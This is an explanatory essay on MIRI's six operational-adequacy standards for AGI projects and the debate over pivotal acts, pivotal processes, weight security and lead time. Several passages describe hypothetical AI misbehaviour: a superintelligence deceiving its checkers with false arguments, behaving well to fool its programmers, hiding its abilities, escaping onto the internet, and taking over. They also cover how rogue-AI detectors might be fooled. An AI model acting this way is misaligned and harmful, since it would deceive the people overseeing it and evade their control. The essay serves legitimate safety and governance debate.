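# Are Strict Operational Standards for AI Developers Unnecessary? The Arguments and the Evidence

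## What the six standards require and the ways of rejecting them

Operational adequacy is a standard for organizations that try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, developed it in 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. A project meets the standard only if it does well enough on six dimensions at once: trustworthy command, closure, operational security, commitment to the common good, alignment mindset and resources. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend and avoid what they would forbid. Critics dispute that any single developer has to meet this standard. They argue that public releases, competing companies, regulators and outside testers can catch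 a developer's mistakes, and some add that a closed and powerful project would itself be dangerous.

### Where the list came from

Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022) gives the full list. He wrote it in November 2017 as an informal reply to an AI researcher. Yudkowsky had been complaining that AGI had no "good guy group", no project that someone who wanted to serve the common good could sensibly join. The researcher asked what such a project would need, and what minimal, adequate and good performance would look like on each point. Yudkowsky says he tends to sort things into adequate and not adequate, but he supplied graded levels.

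Within weeks, MIRI (2017) published a one-sentence version in a fundraising post that December. The post used "operationally adequate" for a project with the six qualities (MIRI counted heavy priority for alignment work as a separate, seventh item) and a lead large enough to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI believed that no existing project met all the conditions, though it saw ways one might. It promised to say more about the criteria but did not do so for more than four years. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explains that some of the topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it felt comfortable publishing.

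Rob Bensinger of MIRI published the 2017 text on 30 May 2022, lightly edited and with reminders of its age between the sections. He explained the timing in the comments. Some MIRI staff had wanted to release the list for years, but every attempt at a proper revision had fallen short, so he proposed publishing something close to the original draft. MIRI had also grown less sure of the best path and had come to put more weight on candid public discussion. Writing also had fewer competing priorities, since Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares felt that their past alignment research had failed and were no longer concentrating on it. Bensinger added that no AGI project of 2022 came anywhere near adequacy on all six dimensions. Two years later Malo (2024), the institute's chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly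 enough to prevent human extinction.

### How developers build and release a model

Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks, which makes AGI a matter of degree. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls the concept highly contested and argues that the field should stop organizing itself around it. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need an exact threshold for AGI, because it concerns the point at which a system becomes powerful enough that a careless operator could destroy the world with it.

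The systems that might get there are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network does its task better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored in a file. A thief who copies the file, and has the computers to run it, has the model without having paid for the training, which is why so much of the argument about security concerns weights.

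Bengio and colleagues divide development into six stages, which overlap in practice. The developer first collects and cleans a huge body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, the model learns general patterns from that data. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones, alternating this with testing until the results are satisfactory. Fourth, the developer joins the model to other software, such as filters that block harmful requests or tools that let the model act on a computer. The fifth stage is release, and the sixth is monitoring, in which the developer gathers feedback and fixes problems that arise in use.

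Testing before release can change what a company does. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

"Release" can mean several different things. A company may use a model only for its own work (internal deployment), let customers reach it through a website or programming interface while keeping the weights on its own machines, or publish the weights for anyone to download. A company cannot recall weights once it has published them. Outsiders know little about internal deployment, and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems, has written with colleagues on how to govern it. Many developers rely on iterative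 deployment, releasing systems in steps and using what goes wrong to make the next one safer.

Lead time is how long a project could pause for safety work before a rival reached the same capability. Theft, publication and distillation all shorten it. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This does not require access to the stronger model's weights, but it cannot by itself make the rival's model more capable than the one it copies.

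### The six dimensions

Trustworthy command concerns who controls the project's code and know-how, including any running AGI, in law and in practice. Yudkowsky's example of failure was Elon Musk, who he said had apparently wanted in December 2015 to open-source superhumanly capable AI. Yudkowsky wrote that if Musk could sway a majority of OpenAI's board, then OpenAI did not reach even the lowest level. (Musk left that board in February 2018.) The MIRI follow-up requires that everyone in command understand how hard and dangerous alignment is, and that non-technical leaders be unable to interfere or object if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project.

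Closure and operational security (opsec) both keep information inside a project. Closure is the organization's ability to keep code and ideas within a trusted group and not publish them by default. Opsec protects them from people who try to steal them, above all foreign intelligence services. A company could guard its servers well and still fail on closure because its researchers publish their methods at conferences.

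Commitment to the common good covers both the welfare of people alive now and a good far future, which Yudkowsky expects to include enhanced humans and minds that run on computers. At the adequate level, he asks for an explicit commitment to something like coherent extrapolated volition, his term for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. He also asks for restraint, so that the project does not carry out every plan its leaders think is a good idea.

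Yudkowsky considers alignment mindset the hardest dimension. It means expecting alignment to be terribly difficult, and having someone with real authority who can foresee failures and devise deep remedies for them. He contrasts this with "ordinary paranoia", which guards against the dangers one already has in mind. People who lack the skill tend not to recognize it in others, so a new project will by default lack it and not notice. He wrote that, as of 2017, giving a new project this mindset essentially meant trusting him or Soares, though he would not rule out a project under Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with a rival scheme. He also advised recruiting from computer security as well as machine learning.

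Resources are money, researchers, computing power and unpublished insights, and whether a project has enough is judged by its lead over less cautious competitors. Yudkowsky is slightly inconsistent about how long that lead should be, asking for a year or more in his summary but two years at his adequate level.

| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Control does not lie with people who oppose the very idea of alignment or want an AGI in every household | A contract gives control of the code to the alignment-aware group and not to the board | All of command, every board member included, understands the danger; the board accepts measures to erase the disks if it ever tries to publish the AI |
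| Closure | Staff may keep work secret, at some personal cost | A closed group inside the project, with the leadership's backing, understands why secrecy matters | Everyone agrees with closure, and information goes only to those who need it |
| Opsec | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Encryption and non-disclosure agreements; "your little brother" cannot steal the code | Major governments cannot steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort; all staff pass clearance-style screening; the code runs offline in a guarded room |
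| Common good | Leaders do not praise dictatorship and speak vaguely of sharing the benefits | Leaders openly favor kindness and a good long-run civilization, and would release a cancer cure if they could | An explicit long-run commitment to humanity's considered wishes; avoiding harm to humanity comes first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely see that an AI will not simply obey, and have hired people to look into it | The safety team's work is neither obvious nor wrong; leaders expect some extra effort | The project treats building AGI as mostly a matter of aligning it; a technical lead who can devise new deep measures has almost unlimited authority |
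| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | Near the largest laboratories in size; can get a year ahead on a chosen goal | A two-year lead that rivals could not obviously close |

Three of the dimensions also have an "excellent" level. Excellent command would mean that no local authority could undo the safety measures, and excellent opsec would mean military-grade protection. Yudkowsky did not see how anyone could pursue either without making matters worse. Excellent resources would mean that much of the research community recognizes one project as the one that good people join. He added a further level, "unrealistic", for resources alone. It would be a single global effort modeled on the Manhattan Project, and he told readers not to try to create it.

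Yudkowsky rates a project on each dimension by its weakest part. If a project with adequate closure merges with one whose closure is only improving, he rates the merged project's closure as improving. By the same rule, having some unscreened people in the building lowers the security of the whole project.

### Four claims that critics run together

Critics of the standards make at least four different claims, and an argument for one of them often passes as an argument for another.

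Some argue that the standards follow from a mistaken strategy. Yudkowsky chose them for a careful project that must build a limited AGI and use it for a pivotal act before a less careful rival catches up. By a pivotal act he means a single action that stops anyone else from destroying the world with AI. Someone who thinks that no such act is needed, or that nobody should attempt one, can reject the standards too. Mitchell_Porter, a commenter on Yudkowsky's text, made a similar objection. He described the aim as building an AI that can take over the world without killing anyone. He preferred to work out in advance how to make a superintelligence benevolent and then spread that knowledge widely, so that whoever built one first would know what to do.

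A critic can also accept that AGI is very dangerous but deny that one organization has to provide all the protection. On this view, other institutions can make up for what a developer lacks. Regulators can set limits, outside testers can find faults that insiders missed, and competitors and the public can expose a bad product before a worse one arrives. The critic has to make this case separately for each standard, because an outside body that foresees failures the developer would miss does not thereby protect the model's weights from theft.

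These are the only two claims that say, strictly, that the standards are unnecessary. The others are objections of a different kind.

One way to reject the standards is to argue that pursuing them does harm. Another commenter, CronoDAS, objected that secrecy breeds groupthink and shuts out the person who might have warned you that you were about to do something stupid. Others fear what a closed project with a long lead could do with its power. These objections don't show whether the standards are needed, because a measure can do serious harm and still be the only one that works.

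The remaining claim is that nobody can meet the standards. The commenter lc doubted that even the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, could do AI research at the required level, arguing that its leaders could not tell a breakthrough from a bluff. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that adequate closure and excellent opsec would not stop researchers from quitting and taking what they had learned to a competitor. If no organization can reach the levels in the table, they are useless as a guide to running a project. That does not show that a project could safely do without them, and someone who thought them both necessary and unreachable would conclude that nobody should build AGI.

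### Who holds which view

On the side of the standards, or of the view of alignment behind them:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the list.
- Nate Soares of MIRI, who shares Yudkowsky's view of how hard alignment is.
- Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who published the list and defended the strategy in the comments.
- John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, whom *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* groups with Yudkowsky and Soares as believing that humanity gets only one shot at AGI.

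Among those who reject the standards or some part of the reasoning:

- Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who proposes a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions reach the same safety through many smaller steps.
- Paul Christiano, who, like the staff of the major AI laboratories, does not share the one-shot view.
- Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who expect AI to spread gradually and place much of the defense outside the developer.
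- Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, who warn that a single centralized project would concentrate power.

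## Why some hold that one project must meet all six

The case for the standards works backward from a good long-run future. In its December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI asked how such a future would most likely come about, then asked the same question of each answer until it reached something people could do at the time. The adequate project was near the bottom of that chain, as the most likely way to achieve everything above it.

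### The plan, from the good outcome down

Each item on MIRI's list needs the one after it:

1. A good long-run future for all sentient beings, which humanity has had time to think through.
2. A stable period in which people can do that thinking.
3. An end to the acute risk period, the years in which someone could destroy the world soon after learning to build AGI.
4. A technology that ends the acute risk period.
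5. An AGI that develops this technology by carrying out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
6. A minimal aligned AGI, with only the abilities those tasks demand.
7. An operationally adequate project that has a technological lead and understands how its system breaks problems down and solves them.
8. Early choices by leading researchers in favor of designs that people can understand and align.

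The top of the list reflects a worry about haste. MIRI held that nobody can yet say with confidence what the best future looks like, and that anyone who locks in an answer under time pressure will probably get it catastrophically wrong. On this view, the danger has to end before people can start deliberating about that future. Replying to Mitchell_Porter in the comments under Yudkowsky's list, Bensinger similarly argued that early AGI systems will have bugs, and that people will need decades of experience with them before they can build one that fully shares human values.

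This is why the plan requires so little of the first AGI. Bensinger's test case was an AI that can safely put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. Such a system doesn't need to know what a good society is. He thought building it would be vastly easier than building an AI to carry out coherent extrapolated volition, and about as hard as whatever task would end the acute risk period. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubted that it would be vastly easier. She argued that what an agent wants might have a short mathematical description, whereas a phrase like "without undesirable side effects" hides a great deal of complexity. Bensinger conceded that she might be right about the difficulty, but replied that nobody could get an AI to carry out coherent extrapolated volition within a few months or years of the first AGI, which he thought was all the time there would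 be.

Limiting a system to few abilities does not justify doing less to make it safe. Bensinger wrote *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* partly because readers had taken "minimal aligned" to mean "minimally aligned". Developers should also over-engineer for safety, so that the system fails safely if it turns out much smarter than they intended.

He also corrected people who took the list for MIRI's own plan. MIRI wasn't trying to build AGI. The list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and a footnote to the 2017 post allowed for less likely paths that deserved some of the world's effort. That is a weaker claim than "one project must meet all six". It gives a reason to put most of one's effort into getting an adequate project, but it leaves open that some other arrangement could work. People who hold the stronger claim also need to show that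 ordinary measures cannot end the acute risk period.

### Why a single act

Yudkowsky made that argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argued that weaker and weaker groups will gain this ability because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If all the large developers held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. It also doesn't help if a careful developer builds only weak, harmless systems, because a less careful one will build a stronger system a few months later.

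The leader therefore has to use its AGI for a pivotal act while few others have AGI. Yudkowsky argued that no AI too weak to be dangerous could perform such an act. If one could stop every other project, he reasoned, people could probably do so already without it. Since they can't, the act must require abilities beyond theirs, and a system with those abilities is lethal if badly aligned.

A participant in a September 2021 chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, suggested a way around this. People can often check an argument or a proof that they could not have produced, so they might be able to vet a superhuman plan before carrying it out. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could write false arguments that fool the checkers, so they would need grounds to trust it before they read anything. This reply works well against a system far smarter than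 its checkers, but less well against the participant's actual proposal, which was to use weaker AIs to speed up work that people already know how to check. Yudkowsky objected that this would be too slow, because he expected someone to end the world with stolen code decades before the work was finished.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to destroy the world's graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train AI. He calls it a stand-in and says he does not advocate it. Tiny machines hunting for chips all over the world would have to cope with a very complicated environment, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He picked the example because it demands roughly the right amount of power, and because he believes that every real candidate is politically unacceptable to discuss. He has said that he has an easier act in mind but has not described it. MIRI's 2017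 post likewise mentions "a number of plausible future technologies" without naming them. Readers can therefore see how much power Yudkowsky thinks the act requires but cannot judge whether any act would work, which is a serious gap in the case. Critch and Christiano deny that any single act has to settle the matter.

### The year of holding a half-safe system

This strategy places demands on an organization because of a premise in the closing remarks of Yudkowsky's list. He expects the project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it cannot yet align well enough to use for the pivotal act. During that time, anyone who has the system can make it lethal by removing its safeguards.

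The demand for operational security follows from this. A thief could end the world with a stolen copy without knowing anything about alignment, and thieves who know nothing about it are the most likely to use the copy. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky imagined the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each stealing the code. In his scenario, China and Russia sensibly leave it alone, but France gives it to three French companies, and everybody dies. Every holder has to show restraint, which becomes less likely as copies spread. If four groups had the system and each had an independent 90 percent chance of leaving it alone, the chance that all four would do so is about 66 percent. With ten groups, it falls to about 35 percent.

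Yudkowsky argued that a developer has to stop publishing its methods well before AGI is imminent. If it waits until the next system will obviously be AGI, rivals will already have nearly all the ingredients and need perhaps three more months. He described a scale of disclosure that runs from a quiet internal result through an announcement, a paper and the code to the model itself. Each step uses up more of the time left before AGI and earns the researcher more prestige. He wanted DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to let its researchers keep discoveries to themselves without losing pay or promotions. His adequate level also limits information within the company to those who need it, because if 150 people know an idea, some of them will talk about it socially, and system administrators can copy the files.

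The premise also affects who may be in command, since the project's leaders hold the same lethal system a thief would and could turn it up too early. Yudkowsky thought that fear of an arms race might push even worried builders to do this. A board member who doesn't understand the danger may see only a finished product and a competitor catching up, so the adequate level applies to the board too.

A project needs enough resources to spend a year on safety work before its rivals catch up. With a six-month lead, they would catch up halfway through, however well the project guarded its files. The two-year lead that Yudkowsky rates as adequate covers the expected year and leaves some room for error.

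The case for these demands is only as strong as its premise. A project that could align its system within weeks would not need to guard it for long. The demands would also be less strict if stolen copies were hard to use, for instance because the thief lacked the computing power to run the system at a dangerous scale.

### A leak in month 6

An example with invented numbers shows how the requirements interact. A project obtains a dangerous, unfinished system in month 0, 24 months ahead of its nearest rival, and needs 12 months of safety work. If nothing leaks, the project finishes that work in month 12, a year before the rival obtains a comparable system.

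Now suppose someone steals a copy of the system in month 6. The rival no longer has to invent it and needs only three months to get it running at full strength, so it is ready in month 9, when the project still has three months of safety work left. The project can then either act with a system it doesn't trust or let the rival go first, and the plan fails either way.

Let *L* be the lead, *S* the months of safety work, *t* the month of the leak and *r* the months the rival needs after the leak. The rival arrives in month min(*L*, *t* + *r*), and the plan works only if that is month *S* or later.

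| Lead (*L*) | Safety work (*S*) | Leak (*t*) | Rival arrives (*r* = 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months | none | month 24 | 12 months to spare |
| 24 months | 12 months | month 6 | month 9 | fails by 3 months |
| 48 months | 12 months | month 6 | month 9 | fails by 3 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | month 10 | month 13 | 1 month to spare |
| 24 months | 8 months | month 6 | month 9 | 1 month to spare |

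Doubling the lead to 48 months doesn't help, because the leak now determines when the rival arrives. This is the best argument for Yudkowsky's rule that a project is only as good as its weakest part, since extra money cannot repair bad security. The last row helps his critics, though, because someone who expects the safety work to take eight months can accept every other number and conclude that the project survives the leak. The calculation also assumes that the rival will use the system recklessly. Any estimate of how often such leaks would happen depends on the record of real secret programs. The Manhattan Project, for example, lost bomb designs to Soviet spies.

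### The first critical try

The demand for an alignment mindset also rests on the claim that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". In *AGI Ruin* this means the first time anyone runs a system at a level of intelligence where a misaligned one would kill everybody. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot learn from a failure that kills them, and Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from this. He expects that people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also sets a low bar for success, and would accept a system that can perform the pivotal act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

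A developer may face the critical try before releasing anything. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI gets onto the internet without permission and builds something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. In another, the AI pays an unwitting person to mix the ingredients of a self-replicating molecular machine. Either could happen during internal deployment, before the public or a regulator has seen the product. If he is right about where the threshold lies, releasing systems in steps doesn't help with the failure that matters most.

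Yudkowsky argues that practice on weaker systems is not enough. Developers have to train an AI while its mistakes are harmless and then rely on that training when its mistakes could do harm, and a much smarter AI has options that never came up in training. Some problems may not appear until then. An AI can't behave well just to deceive its programmers until it is clever enough to think of doing so, and a test can only imitate the situation of an AI with a real chance of overpowering its makers. Yudkowsky accepts that developers could provoke such problems early in the laboratory, and that this would help if they foresaw all the important ones and their fixes still worked on the smarter AI, but he doubts that they can do both. He therefore demands a technical leader with the authority and skill to anticipate failures that nobody has yet observed.

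### Why they expect sharp gains

The first critical try would worry people less if AI systems became dangerous slowly and predictably. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* lists a sharp discontinuity in capabilities at AGI among the beliefs of this camp. Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people, in effect, to leave as many descendants as possible, and for most of their history their behavior roughly fit that goal. Then, late and very quickly by evolution's standards, they developed contraception and much else that broke this fit. He expects many AI safeguards to fail at about the same time after a similarly rapid gain in ability.

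He also argues that a system's abilities should improve faster than its aims. When a system holds a false belief about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. Training does not similarly correct a goal that matches what the developers want in every training case but departs from it elsewhere. He adds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, so a training process that finds it will produce a system good at many things at once. He knows of no equally simple core for alignment.

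Yudkowsky admits that the evolutionary argument rests on a single case. He anticipates the reply that training adjusts a neural network in much finer detail than evolution adjusted human brains, but he dismisses it as a rationalization without rebutting it. One participant in the 2021 chat also expected designers to notice signs of bad goals earlier, in simpler systems, and fix them.

Yudkowsky moved toward a less abrupt view of AI progress in that chat. He had once thought that a fast jump would require an AI to improve its own design. By 2021 he had seen simple systems improve greatly with just more computing power, so fast gains seemed possible without self-improvement. This also made it more plausible to him that AI would stay for a while above people in some ways but short of superintelligence. The one-year premise depends on such a period, because if an AI went from harmless to unstoppable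 overnight, the project would never have a year to guard a half-safe system.

### From a careful project to a worldwide halt

In 2021 Yudkowsky saw little point in frightening the public about AI. He asked what good a delay of three months or two years would do if everyone still died, and he worried that officials would respond to the fear by starting a government race to build AGI first. But in early 2023 he wrote an op-ed for *TIME* calling for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the op-ed was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing.

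His institute changed course too. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide, and argued that nothing less would prevent disaster. It had also gained some hope that governments might agree to a very long stop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an example of such a treaty for MIRI. It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain kinds of research. These limits address computing power and algorithms, the two sources of progress that Yudkowsky had said in 2022 would both have to stop.

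MIRI no longer treats a single leading project as the best hope, either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its governance researchers, compares four possible futures, including one in which the United States races to build superintelligence and takes control of AI development worldwide. The researchers find an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every future except the one where countries jointly build the means to halt dangerous AI work.

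The people who held the original view still believe that humanity gets one critical try and that time is short, but they no longer expect any project to be ready and have changed their remedy. Showing that no pivotal act is needed would therefore answer the 2017 plan but leave much of their present position intact. An argument against the claim that humanity gets only one critical try would weaken both.

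MIRI (2026) wrote in May that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By October 2026 MIRI was also circulating a memo of statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures as evidence that Beijing would be willing to negotiate.

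## The reply that no single act has to decide the outcome

In June 2022 Paul Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which begins with nineteen points of agreement. Christiano thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He expects little time between weak systems and very strong ones, and he accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he calls an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He thinks many modest contributions can reduce the danger without any one of them being decisive.

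### How aligned systems could lower the risk

Christiano expects aligned AI systems to contribute in three ways. They can speed up alignment research, help people demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned system would be, and use up "free energy", his term for the opportunities that an unaligned system might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Badly secured computers and profitable inventions that nobody has made yet are plausible examples. If aligned systems have already secured the computers and made the inventions, a later unaligned system of similar strength has fewer ways to gain an advantage.

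Christiano expects AI systems to produce ideas, find faults in them and suggest repairs well before any system can double the pace of AI research. By the time one can, he thinks, it will also greatly speed up alignment research. He thinks people can use this help because, in almost any field of research, checking a result is much easier than producing it. Some readers disputed this. One cited Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem, which mathematicians generally accepted for eleven years before someone refuted it. Kempe's mistake was unintentional, and an AI trying to mislead its checkers could make an error that is harder to find.

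The argument about free energy depends on AI progress being gradual. Christiano argues that before anyone has a system able to overpower humanity with nanotechnology, people will have slightly weaker systems, which will already have either transformed research or killed everyone by more ordinary means. He doubts that a capable system could hide its abilities, since developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things and so select against systems that hold back. Even if he is right, the owners of an aligned system might not let it take every opportunity. One commenter pointed out that they may not trust it to secure their nuclear weapons, and that laws and borders will restrict what it does. A rogue system would ignore those limits and could still find many opportunities.

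Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without argument. His list is therefore more useful as a guide to what one must believe to think a pivotal act is unnecessary than as proof that it is unnecessary.

### Why states would resist

Christiano's case against the act itself relies on fewer assumptions about AI. He argues that if a lab gained overwhelming hard power, even if it used that power only for one limited purpose, such as restricting powerful computers, it would also be able to dictate a new world order. States would see this as a threat to their existence, and he thinks they would be right. He believes Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how forcefully governments would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret.

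Christiano then compares the lab's route with ordinary politics. Persuading governments to restrict computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Yudkowsky puts humanity's overall chance of survival so low that even an unusual success is probably more likely. Christiano argues that preferring the lab's route would require extreme confidence about the details of government, and that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to know enough about them to justify it. MIRI's later campaign for an international halt uses the kind of political influence that Christiano preferred, although MIRI turned to it because it had lost hope that a project would align an AGI in time.

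A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* noted that people use "pivotal act" to mean either gaining control over the world forever or only preventing any other AGI from doing so, which might be much easier. Christiano's objection still applies to the second, more modest-sounding act, because a lab that can stop every government from building AGI can override those governments on the matter they may care about most.

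### What the intention does to a project

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch considers the years before the act, when a project is planning to shut down its rivals by hacking them, destroying their hardware, turning the public against them or threatening them. The project has to hire people who will at least tolerate this, and other institutions will not want to work with it. As it grows and some staff leave, those who remain will start to suspect one another of abandoning the plan. If they ever control a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Departing staff will also tell other developers about the plan. Those developers will fear for their property and even their safety, and will take more risks to get to AGI first.

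Some of these harms weaken the qualities that the six standards demand. In a later post, Critch imagines a chief executive wondering whether such employees will sneak out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company for their own idea of the greater good. The 2017 plan depends on people who can leave a lethal system alone for a year, but it would recruit people who believe that a good enough cause justifies breaking into other people's computers.

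These are predictions, and Critch had no example of a project that had tried. He wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy, though he had met at least a dozen people who seriously did. John Wentworth answered that listing the downsides was not enough, because the alternative might be far less likely to work. Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act without considering the fear and panic that intending it would cause beforehand. Wentworth understood the point but still guessed that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how others would react.

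Another commenter challenged the plan by asking what would happen afterward. Every government would regard the team as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories. To prevent that, the team's AI would have to defeat the world's armies, and the team would probably have to govern as well. To the commenter, an AI that could do all this safely did not seem much easier to build than a fully aligned one. That is a serious problem for Yudkowsky, since the main attraction of a pivotal act was that it required only a limited AGI. A defender suggested propaganda, or tiny machines that survive and keep destroying new chips, but admitted that neither was realistic.

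### A process in place of an act

Critch still wants the world to change course. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, also from June 2022, he separates the outcome from the way people bring it about. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all, and a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the devices in their own territories.

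Critch thinks humanity should have ways of destroying computers in an emergency, but wants someone other than the AGI developers to prepare them. One of his reasons is that an AGI that recommends such a drastic intervention might be deceiving its makers. He expects a gradual process to be safer than a single act because the world changes a piece at a time, and easier because no single group alarms everyone else. He grants that the coordination would be very difficult and does not predict that humanity will manage it.

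A milder form of the idea has appeared in mainstream security writing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) calls for a US "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and then detect and contain threats, from phishing emails to malicious DNA designs. Such models could remove some of Christiano's free energy, but guarding possible targets does not stop anyone from training a dangerous AI elsewhere.

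Yudkowsky asked Critch who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Yudkowsky explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less frightening until Critch made it less vague. The complaint is fair, since Critch had asked readers to assume that the immune system would be enough.

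Other commenters did some of the work of making it concrete. One who had worked on secure hardware sketched a design in which a cluster of machines inspects network traffic. A supervising computer accepts only encrypted messages in a fixed format, and people review each alarm before anyone acts on it. An attacker who broke into an inspecting machine could then do little more than send a false alarm or suppress a real one. The bigger difficulty was to decide what a rogue AI looks like. Another commenter worked through the options:

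- A crude detector that reacts readily will shut down computers everywhere.
- A crude detector that reacts reluctantly will miss a rogue AI.
- A precise detector that nobody updates has to be right about AI systems that do not exist yet.
- A precise detector that people keep updating gives attackers a way in through the updates.

A coalition would have to recognize rogue AIs, but so would a single lab that tried to police the world's computers. A lab that destroyed every GPU would avoid this problem, though one commenter expected people to design chips that the machines destroying them would not recognize as GPUs.

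Vanessa Kosoy takes a middle position. She dislikes the phrase "pivotal act" because it carries too many assumptions and tends to start political arguments, so she prefers to talk about an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI. This could be one lab's intervention or a network that many countries run for decades, and she thinks nobody yet knows what form it will take. But she keeps the 2017 plan's requirement that someone build an aligned AI capable enough to be useful in the defense. She is also less confident than Christiano that weaker systems will do much of the work first, because she finds a fairly rapid jump in AI abilities plausible.

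### The least careful developer

A slower process still has to stop the least careful actor, so Yudkowsky's objection to joint restraint by the large developers applies here too. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he extended it to governments. He thought that even a handful of major governments could not prevent somebody else from building AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

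Bensinger welcomed pivotal processes as an option but raised a related objection in the comments on Critch's second post. He expects careful projects to be much slower than careless ones, so each additional partner or approval gives the careless ones more time. He compared this with the American ban on unapproved COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but he thought the shortage of tests did far more harm. He estimated a 2 to 5 percent chance that, if the future is saved, pivotal processes will be what saves it. A commenter who favored gradual change gave pivotal acts about the same odds. Neither derived the figure from anything, which suggests there was little evidence on this part of the debate.

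*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* extends the worry to the period after developers learn to align AGI with its owner's wishes. If nobody performs a pivotal act, more and more people will own AGIs that can improve themselves. Sooner or later, an owner may tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Better network security might not help, because the AGI could get around it. On this view, the number of owners matters more once AGIs are aligned, because an AGI that follows instructions is only as safe as the person giving them.

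Christiano would have to answer that a careless developer's system would arrive in a world with many aligned systems about as strong. That is reassuring only if attack is not much easier than defense. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* favors a "Swiss cheese" approach, with several imperfect layers of defense so that one layer stops what another lets through. But it concludes that the balance between attack and defense is uncertain, and that humanity might face an existential threat even after solving alignment. Kosoy adds that aligned systems may perform worse than unaligned ones. The larger that penalty, the more the world has to rely on governments to hold back the unaligned ones.

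Wentworth doubted that governments would act, because of their record on gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. Scientists had demonstrated frightening results and many people had ideas for regulation, yet the world had not banned the work. He thought AI would be harder still, since its dangers are less obvious and far more money is at stake. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first and then talk about AI. About a year later, Wentworth wrote that he deserved to lose some credit for his objection, because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping work on AI capabilities, though he still saw no ban coming. His concession lends some support to Critch's claim that outsiders respond to evidence, but a marginal response would not stop the least careful developer.

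### What reality will not force anyone to do

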